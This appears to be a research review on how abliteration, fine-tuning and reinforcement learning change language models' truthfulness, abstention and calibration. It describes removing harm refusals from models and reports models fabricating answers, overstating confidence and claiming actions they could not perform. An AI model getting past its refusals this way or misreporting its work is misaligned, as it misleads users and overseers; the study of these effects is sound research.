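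## What removing harm refusals does to truthfulness and expressed doubt

Abliteration has a reputation for removing refusals and changing little else, and most benchmarks support this. When Arditi and colleagues abliterated 13 chat models, scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than one point on average, but TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. In its multiple-choice form, evaluators measure how much probability the model gives to true and false answers that someone else wrote, rather than having the model write its own.

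### How large the drop is

Arditi and colleagues highlight the largest model in each of five families, and these lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Across all 13 models, losses ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points and averaged 3.2. Larger models lost less in every family. The four Qwen models, for example, lost 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

That pattern with size did not hold in newer models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating the standard refusal direction in seven of them lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 7.5 points and the 3-billion one lost 3.0. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports losses of 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

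A fourth paper, *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026), used a different method, though it is sometimes counted as a replication. Nanfack and colleagues reshape the activations for harmful prompts to resemble those for harmless ones, usually in just one or two layers. They describe the edited model's performance on TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks as comparable to the original's.

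Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is affected because it covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B began its answer by saying that the question rested on a misconception. Contradicting the user is a little like refusing, so an edit that suppresses one might suppress the other. If so, part of the drop is a real loss of honesty, because an honest model should correct a false premise. None of these papers tested that explanation.

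Some of the damage is avoidable. Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for a refusal direction by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. This direction removed refusals about as well as the standard direction, but the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average. The standard direction therefore seems to capture something besides refusal. The remaining drop could be more closely tied to refusal itself, or the penalty may not have covered the right prompts.

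A drop of a few points on multiple-choice questions doesn't show how often a model will write something false. A draft from July 2026 describes an attempt to measure this, but it is weak evidence. The automated filter of the online forum LessWrong rejected it under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited, and its results rest on a single edit of each model.

According to the draft, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model distinguished true statements from false ones with an accuracy of 0.873 before abliteration and 0.867 after. But when the models wrote answers to TruthfulQA questions, the share containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% in Qwen and from 42.2% to 47.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. It barely changed in Gemma-2-9B (31.5% to 30.8%). Language models graded the answers, and they agreed only moderately with human labels.

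If these results hold up, abliteration damaged self-expression and left self-knowledge mostly intact, as Shi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the Gemma result is hard to reconcile with Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, in which Gemma 2 9B lost the most of any model, at 8.3 points. The discrepancy may come from differences between the two scoring methods or from chance variation between edits.

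### What a low KL divergence can miss

People who abliterate models often check for side effects with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives each possible next piece of text $x$ a probability $P(x)$ and the edited model gives it $Q(x)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

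A value of zero means the two models give identical probabilities. Researchers usually average the value over a set of ordinary, harmless prompts, often using only the first token of each reply.

An average over ordinary prompts cannot show a change that occurs only on questions about misconceptions or invented people. Comparing only the first word of the replies can also miss a change, because a hedged answer and a flat one can start with the same words. If a model used to end its answer with "but I'm not certain" and no longer does, the divergence at the first word may be zero.

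Even a check on the right questions could miss the change. Suppose a model is torn between a true answer and a false one, giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and abliteration swaps the two. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.08$$

If this happens on one question in ten and nothing else changes, the average divergence is about 0.008. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared several ways of removing refusals and accepted edits with a divergence of up to 0.1. The model in this example would be well within that limit, even though its preferred answer has changed on a tenth of the questions.

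In the results from Arditi and colleagues, divergence was a poor guide to how much an edit lowered a model's TruthfulQA score. Their edit to Yi 6B had a divergence of 0.046 and lowered the score by 5.9 points, while their edit to Llama-2 13B had twice the divergence, 0.092, and lowered it by 1.4 points. Across all 13 models, the correlation between divergence and loss is about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models. Young also found that divergence at the first token did not put a limit on the loss of capability.

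A large KL divergence is still a useful warning. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports values from 0.043 to 1.646 across eight models edited with one automated tool, even though that tool searches for edits that keep the divergence low. The check may also work better if the divergence is computed over a longer stretch of each answer, as in the penalty that Wollschläger and colleagues used to reduce the TruthfulQA loss. But testing whether an edited model still admits ignorance requires asking it questions that it should decline.

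### Stock-market calls with nothing to refuse

TruthfulQA doesn't measure expressed doubt, but Fafuła (2026) did in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that gave the original models no reason to refuse. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models discuss companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. In the experiment, a model played the fund's research director. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, then bet on whether a company's share price would go up or down.

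The model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and write a one-sentence "confession", a true statement that counted against its own decision. Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated copy of each. Both abliterated copies came from the same publisher. Each model made every call five times, covering 60 companies and 18 weeks, for 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in total.

The original models made all 10,800 of their calls without a single refusal. Any difference in the abliterated copies is therefore a side effect.

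| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered, confirmed |
| Share of calls with confidence of 0.45 or less | No change | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 | Preregistered, but with a word list fixed afterwards |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 | Exploratory |
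| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |

Before collecting the data, Fafuła preregistered three predictions. The first was that abliterated models would bet on a rise more often, and they did. The second was that they would make fewer low-confidence calls, but hardly any model gave a confidence of 0.45 or less, so there was almost nothing to compare. The third was that their confessions would express less doubt. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of doubt words in advance but did so only after the run, so the paper treats this result as exploratory.

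The rising market doesn't explain the extra optimism. Both versions of each model were given the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Betting on a rise isn't dishonest, but the result shows that abliteration changed the models' judgement on a subject unrelated to harm.

The change in Qwen's confidence is closer to a failure of honesty. Abliterated Qwen did no better than a coin flip at predicting share prices, like the other three models, yet its average confidence rose by 0.109. If a model is right about half the time and its confidence is always above 0.5, its calibration error is its average confidence minus 0.5, so the whole increase was added miscalibration. Gemma's confidence fell slightly, so by the same reasoning its calibration improved slightly.

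The fall in the rate of uncertainty words may partly reflect longer confessions. After abliteration, confessions grew by 4.0 words in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen, which lowers the rate per 100 words even if the number of uncertainty words stays the same. This alone could explain Gemma's fall if its original confessions averaged about 11 words. Qwen's would have had to average about four, which is implausible for a full sentence, so Qwen does seem to have used fewer uncertainty words.

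The result also depends on which words count as doubt. Fafuła's "uncertainty" list covers terms for risk and doubt, and a second list covers concessions. With the two combined, expressed doubt still falls in Qwen but rises in Gemma. Leaving concessions out of a measure of doubt is debatable, because a phrase like "although debt is high" points to a weakness in the argument.

Abliterated Gemma used fewer uncertainty words but gave slightly lower confidence figures, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Its decisions were no less stable than before abliteration. In all four models, five repetitions of the same call produced the same bet in 91% to 95% of cases.

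It is unclear how far these results generalise, because they come from one task in Polish, with the model in one role, and the publisher of the abliterated copies has not fully disclosed its procedure. Fafuła also doesn't identify a mechanism. The opposite changes in the two models' confidence suggest that the effect depends on how each model represents refusal and doubt, but nobody has measured how much the refusal and doubt directions overlap in these models.

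### False findings from compression and chat templates

Fafuła nearly published a different result, because abliteration seemed to remove doubt in an earlier pilot, where the low-confidence answers disappeared. But that pilot compared compressed versions of the original and abliterated models, made with different quantizers (programs that store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). It also involved a patched chat template and a change to one of the model's internal components. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed weights, the share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30% after abliteration.

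Another odd result from the pilot later disappeared. Over five repetitions, the model changed its bet in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the uncompressed models. At the time, this could have been mistaken for real uncertainty about the stock market.

The second fault was in the chat template, which converts a conversation into the format a model requires. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible symbols, so the two versions of Gemma received different prompts. Fafuła found this by comparing the models' input token counts, then discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 calls with the correct template.

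Any effect the outdated template has on the answers is real for someone who downloads that copy, but removing refusals didn't cause it. Confusing the two is mainly a risk for studies that compare an original with a copy that someone else made. Arditi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues, and Kabir and Tiganj all edited the models themselves, so an outdated template from a third party can't explain their TruthfulQA results.

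### Removing refusals by training

Training can also remove harm refusals, but in the one direct comparison it damaged honesty far more than abliteration did. Kabir and Tiganj removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: abliteration, supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model wrote its own answers to harmful requests, and a judge model gave higher scores to answers that broke a safety policy more seriously. All three methods made the models comply with nearly every harmful request.

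Kabir and Tiganj then tested the models on TruthfulQA and on questions about things that do not exist. The second test measures fabrication directly, as the share of questions where the model treats the thing as real and invents information about it.

| Version | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, fabrication | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 16.0% |
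| Abliteration | 60.2 | 75.5% | 50.8 | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 60.0 | 98.8% | 45.0 | 97.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.9 | 96.8% | 41.4 | 98.3% |

Abliterated Llama fabricated slightly less often than the original, which agrees with Aaliyan's finding that ablating the refusal direction in the same model did not reduce abstention. Abliterated Qwen's fabrication rate was about 15 points higher than the original Qwen's. The effect of abliteration on abstention therefore seems to vary between models, as its effect on confidence did in Fafuła's experiment.

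TruthfulQA is a poor guide to fabrication. Reinforcement fine-tuning lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by only 2.9 points, about as much as abliteration did, but the model then invented an answer to almost every question about something nonexistent, the worst failure in the table. Abliterated Llama lost more points on TruthfulQA but fabricated less than the fine-tuned Qwen.

The judge's scoring probably explains much of the result of reinforcement fine-tuning. The judge rewarded compliance and marked down declining for any reason, and the models seem to have learned never to decline. They also claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing. The results for supervised fine-tuning are harder to interpret because the training damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 76.9 to 2.4, and a model that impaired may fabricate because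 it can no longer answer competently. Kabir and Tiganj ran each kind of training once, and acknowledge that they did not fully match the training settings.

AI companies also train models without refusals for internal use, usually calling them "helpful-only". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave misaligned responses 7% of the time in the paper's tests. Further fine-tuning on some harmless datasets raised this rate as much as threefold. GPT-4o is not open-weight and the score covers more than honesty, but the result is another sign that training away refusals can affect other behaviour.

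Kabir and Tiganj reduced the fabrication without bringing the refusals back. They briefly trained the reinforcement fine-tuned models to acknowledge when they could not do what the user asked, for example because the request depended on a missing tool or a false premise. Llama's fabrication rate fell from 97.0% to 2.0%, below the original model's 16.0%. Qwen's fell from 98.8% to 78.8%, still above the original model's rate. Both models still complied with most harmful requests.

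This extra training used only 16 example prompts, far too few to teach a model which people and places exist. Llama must therefore have kept most of its internal signal for unfamiliar names even while it wasn't acting on it. The 2.0% may somewhat overstate how well the repair worked, because a test that covers only nonexistent things can't detect whether the model has also started declining questions about real ones.

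## How ordinary fine-tuning erodes abstention and calibration

Kabir and Tiganj's models stopped declining to answer after training that rewarded them for complying with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless material can have a similar effect. People usually train a model to answer trivia or medical exam questions by using questions paired with correct answers. Afterwards, the model often makes up answers to questions that have none, even though every answer in its training examples was correct.

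### Why a model learns always to answer

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. For a question $x$ with example answer $y$, it reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln p(y\mid x)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so when the example answer gains probability, other replies lose it, including "I don't know". Suppose the training data contain a thousand obscure questions, each with a specific answer. Learning one of those facts lowers the loss on one example, but making "I don't know" less probable in general lowers it on every example where the model would have abstained.

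Examples that are new to the model seem to matter most. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses to such questions in its training data. For example, the model produces names and dates if it was trained on responses of that kind. It can also learn to say "I don't know" if that was the response in training, which is how Yang and colleagues' abstention training works.

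Fine-tuning can eliminate abstention entirely. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of facts the models could not have known, two invented and one drawn from news reports published after their original training. They then asked questions the models should decline to answer. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, human judges found no acceptable admission of ignorance from either model, whichever dataset it was trained on. LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights, did little better, with abstention rates between 0% and 15%.

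One of their questions was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer is Pope Francis. The original Llama answered that it had no information about this, but the fully fine-tuned copy answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", although its training data had nothing to do with the question. These are extreme cases, because Shen and colleagues trained the models until they reproduced the new facts almost perfectly. Lighter training may preserve some abstention.

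Fine-tuning doesn't always erode abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tracked a Llama 3.1 base model through the training stages that turn it into a chat model. Abstention tended to improve during supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed, and fell only in a later stage of reinforcement learning. Training can also make models abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models given an "Unknown" option chose it for 34.5% of answerable questions, and attributes most of this excess abstention to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. So the effect depends on the training examples, and the datasets people use to specialise a model rarely include any abstentions.

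### Evidence that the model still knows

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Afterwards, the model declined questions about nonexistent concepts only 14 percentage points more often than answerable ones. They concluded from two kinds of evidence that fine-tuning had damaged the model's self-expression but not its self-knowledge.

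Shi and colleagues then trained the damaged model on examples that included "I don't know". Its honesty recovered substantially after about 60 gradient updates, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. They argue that recovery would have taken longer if the model had lost the ability to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't, so the fine-tuning had probably disrupted only how it expressed that distinction.

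Shi and colleagues got more direct evidence from probes. They trained one at each layer of the fine-tuned model to separate answerable questions from questions with false premises, using a test called FalseQA, and the probes did this well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked well when applied to the fine-tuned one without adjustment. This second result is more informative because a new probe can rely on any trace of the difference that remains in the activations, while an old one works only if the fine-tuned model still encodes the difference in roughly the same way.

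One of several reasons not to read too much into this is that a probe may be detecting how a question is worded. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words in SelfAware's questions. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, while probes on five models' activations reached 0.97 to 0.99. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption, the words alone gave 0.59 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. If wording also reveals the false premises in FalseQA, the probes would keep working after almost any fine-tuning that left the model able to process text.

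Recognising an unanswerable question is also different from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, the average reading of Wagner's answerability probe was 0.90 for questions the model answered correctly, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The probe's output barely depended on whether the model knew the answer. Other probes could predict correctness, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.88 depending on the model, so there does seem to be a separate signal for it. But the FalseQA probes can't show whether that signal survives fine-tuning, and it is the one that matters when a user asks an ordinary question whose answer the model doesn't know.

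The fast recovery is also ambiguous, because a model can learn to decline more often without getting better at choosing when to decline. When Shi and colleagues compared repair methods, the same kind of "I don't know" training raised the model's average F1 score over five tests from 52.0% to 70.6%. Its average Refusal Δ rose only from 31.1 to 33.4 points, so most of the apparent recovery came from the model declining more often in general.

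Shen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result inside their models. Before fine-tuning, the activations for familiar and invented facts formed separate clusters. After fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, the activations for a second, unseen set became indistinguishable from those for familiar facts. However, they relied on a plot of a few main directions in the activations, and a probe can use directions that the plot leaves out. The training data may also matter, since teaching a model detailed facts about invented people and companies seems more likely than teaching it HotpotQA to weaken its distinction between real and invented things. Running probes on Shen and colleagues' models would help settle this.

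### Restoring the neurons that matter for honesty

If the signal survives, a repair should not need to teach the model very much. Shi and colleagues designed one that puts part of the original model back. A neuron here means one row of a weight matrix. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly changes to it affect the model's performance on a small set of honesty examples ($s_{\text{hon}}$) and on examples of the new task ($s_{\text{task}}$). They then ranked the neurons by

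$$r=s_{\text{hon}}\,\ln\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5. One that scores 4 for both gets 0, because restoring it could undo what the user wanted the model to learn.

Of the highest-ranked neurons, they restored only those in the layers where fine-tuning had changed them most, returning them to their values before fine-tuning. This affected about 20% of the parameters. The restored neurons no longer fitted the other 80%, which had changed together during fine-tuning, so the last step adjusted the restored weights to bring each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's.

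| Test | F1, fine-tuned | F1, repaired | Refusal Δ, fine-tuned | Refusal Δ, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent concepts | 35.46% | 71.90% | 13.78 | 35.80 |
| Natural questions altered to be unanswerable | 32.43% | 71.70% | 17.10 | 38.00 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 68.50% | 82.90% | 50.06 | 62.00 |
| SelfAware | 67.01% | 69.40% | 51.14 | 59.80 |
| FalseQA | 56.51% | 68.30% | 23.34 | 17.60 |

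Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%. On four of the five tests, the repaired model also got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, which the "I don't know" training mostly failed to achieve. On the fifth, FalseQA, the gap between them shrank. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because the probes had found the signal intact on FalseQA, so restoring its expression should have widened the gap.

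Both parts of the repair contribute. The average Refusal Δ was 42.6 points with the full method, 36.3 with randomly chosen neurons, and 33.1 without the final adjustment. With neither the targeted neurons nor the final adjustment, it was 23.0, worse than the unrepaired model's 31.1. The method also worked on a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, where it raised the average gap from 34.6 to 46.2 points. It needed 256 examples and about four minutes on one high-end processor.

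Restoring the old weights could bring back lost self-knowledge as well as the lost ability to express it, so the repair's success doesn't prove that the self-knowledge had survived. Shi and colleagues also report that the method recovers only 33.25% of the compromised honesty.

It also requires the weights from before fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, these are easy to get if whoever shares the altered copy names the model it came from. A user who has accidentally damaged a model's honesty can therefore often repair it easily, though this doesn't make the original model harder to damage.

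Retraining on "I don't know" examples remains the more common remedy, but it can make a model severely over-cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved documents. One 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to abstain better, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones, while models without that particular fine-tuning attempted at least 78.7%. The study concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off.

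### Preventing the loss during training

Shen and colleagues tried to prevent fine-tuning from eroding abstention. Their method freezes most of the weights to limit how much the model's activations on unrelated questions can change. It also makes a second version of each training example, with the subject's name replaced by an invented one, and penalises the model if its predictions on that version differ from the original model's. If the training data say where a certain author was born, the model should learn that fact and still abstain when asked about an author it has no information about.

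With this method, the models learned the new facts almost perfectly and abstained on 95% to 100% of the questions they should decline. The best alternative, mixing extra examples of unseen data into the training, gave 49% to 81%. In one test with Llama, abstention was 81% with only the frozen weights, 63% with only the penalty, and 95% with both. The models still recalled 99% of familiar facts correctly, so they hadn't simply learned to decline.

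Some of the test questions contain giveaways such as the word "imaginary", which makes abstaining easier. On invented facts without such cues, the rate was still 91% to 96%. The method needs no "I don't know" examples, so a hospital or law firm could apply it using only its own data. But whoever does the fine-tuning has to know about the problem and want to avoid it.

### Calibration before anyone downloads the model

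An open-weight chat model has usually already lost much of its calibration before release. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. It used the probability a model gave each option as the model's confidence in that option.

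They report that instruction tuning increased calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, roughly tripling it from 0.062 to 0.193, while accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Calibration error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. Putting the questions in the chat format that ordinary users see brought the total increase to 15.8 points.

The errors are even higher when the models state a percentage, at about 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the chat versions in their normal format. This is partly because the test asks about all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that always says "90%" has an average confidence of 0.90, but only 0.25 of the options are right, so its error is 0.65.

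One cause of the miscalibration was that the models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Attributing the answer to the user reduced the error in stated percentages by 0.18 on average. This needs no change to the weights, so anyone running a downloaded copy can do it.

### Why further fine-tuning raises confidence

Further fine-tuning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.7, it is already the model's first choice. Increasing that probability to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.01, so training keeps raising it even though the model's answer stays the same.

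In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and varied how many of the training questions it could already answer. When the model knew most of the material, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps but its confidence kept rising, eventually averaging above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the material was new, accuracy and confidence rose together and calibration was better.

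Choosing training data is therefore difficult, because familiar questions make the model overconfident, while unfamiliar ones, if they always come with an answer, teach it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. Wang and colleagues also found that deleting familiar examples helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Their method keeps all the data but identifies the familiar examples and limits how far training can raise the model's confidence on them. In Llama3-8B, this cut calibration error by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning while maintaining task performance.

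### Slowing down when the loss is high

A more general approach is to change the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, showed that the damage a single update can do to a model's earlier abilities has an upper limit. With learning rate $\eta$, current training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and constants $C_1$ and $C_2$,

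$$\text{forgetting per update}\;\le\;C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}+C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}$$

With a fixed learning rate, this limit is highest when the loss is high, which is usually at the start of training. They therefore set the rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the loss,

$$\eta=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall pace. A batch of examples with a loss of 4 then gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and the main term in the limit stays constant. The limit is only a worst case, so whether the schedule helps in practice is a matter for experiment.

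In their main test, Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, then asked it TruthfulQA questions and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 points | +0.147 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 points | +0.149 |
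| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% | −2.6 points | +0.091 |

The paper reports that standard fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points, or 0.147 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is a large increase, given that a model stating 50% for every answer would have a total score of 0.25. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a common way to limit forgetting, had a worse result, raising the score by 0.175.

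The adaptive schedule preserved general ability much better than calibration. Standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on four benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following by 9.6 points, while the adaptive schedule did not lower it. But the adaptive schedule reduced the increase in the Brier score by only 38%.

Even that improvement may reflect higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence, because the Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes. If a model always states 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the score and a wrong one 0.81. With no change in confidence, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would therefore add about 0.11 to the score, while losing 2.6 points would add about 0.02. On this rough calculation, the smaller drop in accuracy is enough to explain the schedule's whole advantage.

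### Where calibration improved

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning made confidence scores more reliable almost as often as it made them less reliable. Across 216 combinations of three tasks, six models and twelve scores, results were worse in 112 (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). All twelve scores come from the model's probabilities or from how much its answers vary, not from confidence it states in words.

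The study also measures whether the outputs with the highest confidence are the best ones, which is different from measuring calibration error. As with AUROC, a model could become badly overconfident and still do well on this measure.

The nearly even split is probably misleading because some of the twelve scores, such as entropy, go up when a model is less sure, and the paper does not reverse them. An improvement in one of these scores therefore counts as a decline. The average probability of the words in an answer, which goes up with confidence, became a better guide to quality in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on mathematics. The average probability also tended to rise with each pass through the training data, often without any improvement in the answers, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw.

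The clearest improvements came from training a model directly on how confident it should be. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked two models each training question several times and recorded how often the answers agreed. They measured how often answers at each level of agreement were correct, then trained the models to state that accuracy as their confidence. On school mathematics, the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The open-weight Llama-3.1-70B also improved.

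The models became better at judging their answers, though their accuracy stayed about the same. Some of this improvement carried over to medical and legal questions that were not part of the training. But a model trained to state its confidence as a percentage did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve its percentages. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains.

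## How reinforcement learning for reasoning suppresses "I don't know"

Training a model directly on how confident it should be can improve its calibration, but most reinforcement learning for mathematics and code scores only whether the final answer is right. A program checks each reply against the known solution, and "I don't know" never earns more than a guess. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has made models much better at reasoning, and anyone with enough computing power can apply it to an open-weight model after release.

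### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p-L(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50%. The usual reward has no penalty ($L=0$), so any chance of being right is enough. Some developers give −1 to every reply that isn't correct, including "I don't know". This creates the same incentive, because abstaining still scores no better than being wrong.

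The training algorithm turns this incentive into steady pressure against abstaining. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same problem, and each reply gets an "advantage" based on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose a group of eight replies contains one right answer, three wrong ones and four of "I don't know":

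| Reply | Number in the group | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, training discourages "I don't know" just as much as a wrong answer. When none of the eight replies to a problem is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on problems the model sometimes solves, and doesn't encourage it on problems the model can't solve.

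### Mathematics problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect on three Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained each model on 40,007 competition mathematics problems with the usual reward, and told it in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: school word problems, factual questions from SelfAware, and competition problems they altered themselves.

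Another language model altered the problems by removing or blurring a necessary detail, or by introducing a contradiction. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits "starting from 1", so the erased number can't be determined. A model trained with the usual reward assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

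Abstention was already uncommon before training, when each model's average rate on the unanswerable questions was between 0% and 20%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the abstention rate was 9% or less for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Each cell below gives the abstention rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after training on this mixture.

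| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

These rates are far above the models' original ones, so the mixture taught the models to abstain more often rather than just preserving their existing tendency to do so. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data, but it averaged about 90% when they made up 30%.

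The mixture modestly lowered accuracy on answerable mathematics, by an average of 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points across five tests, depending on the model. The largest drop on a single test was 10 points, on a set of only 40 contest problems. Accuracy fell further when half the data was unanswerable, with Llama averaging about 25%, compared with 36% after ordinary training.

The reward helps to explain this cost. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at $q$, and its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable at $p$. Abstaining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so abstaining pays when

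$$p<\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the model cannot tell whether a problem is unanswerable, its best estimate of $q$ is the share of such problems in the training data. If that share is 10%, the model should abstain when its chance of solving the problem is below about 11%. At 50%, it should always abstain. The mixture works well only to the extent that the model can spot the unanswerable problems.

The factual questions were all unanswerable, which makes the result on them less impressive. Song and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the models may have learned to say "I don't know" to any question outside mathematics.

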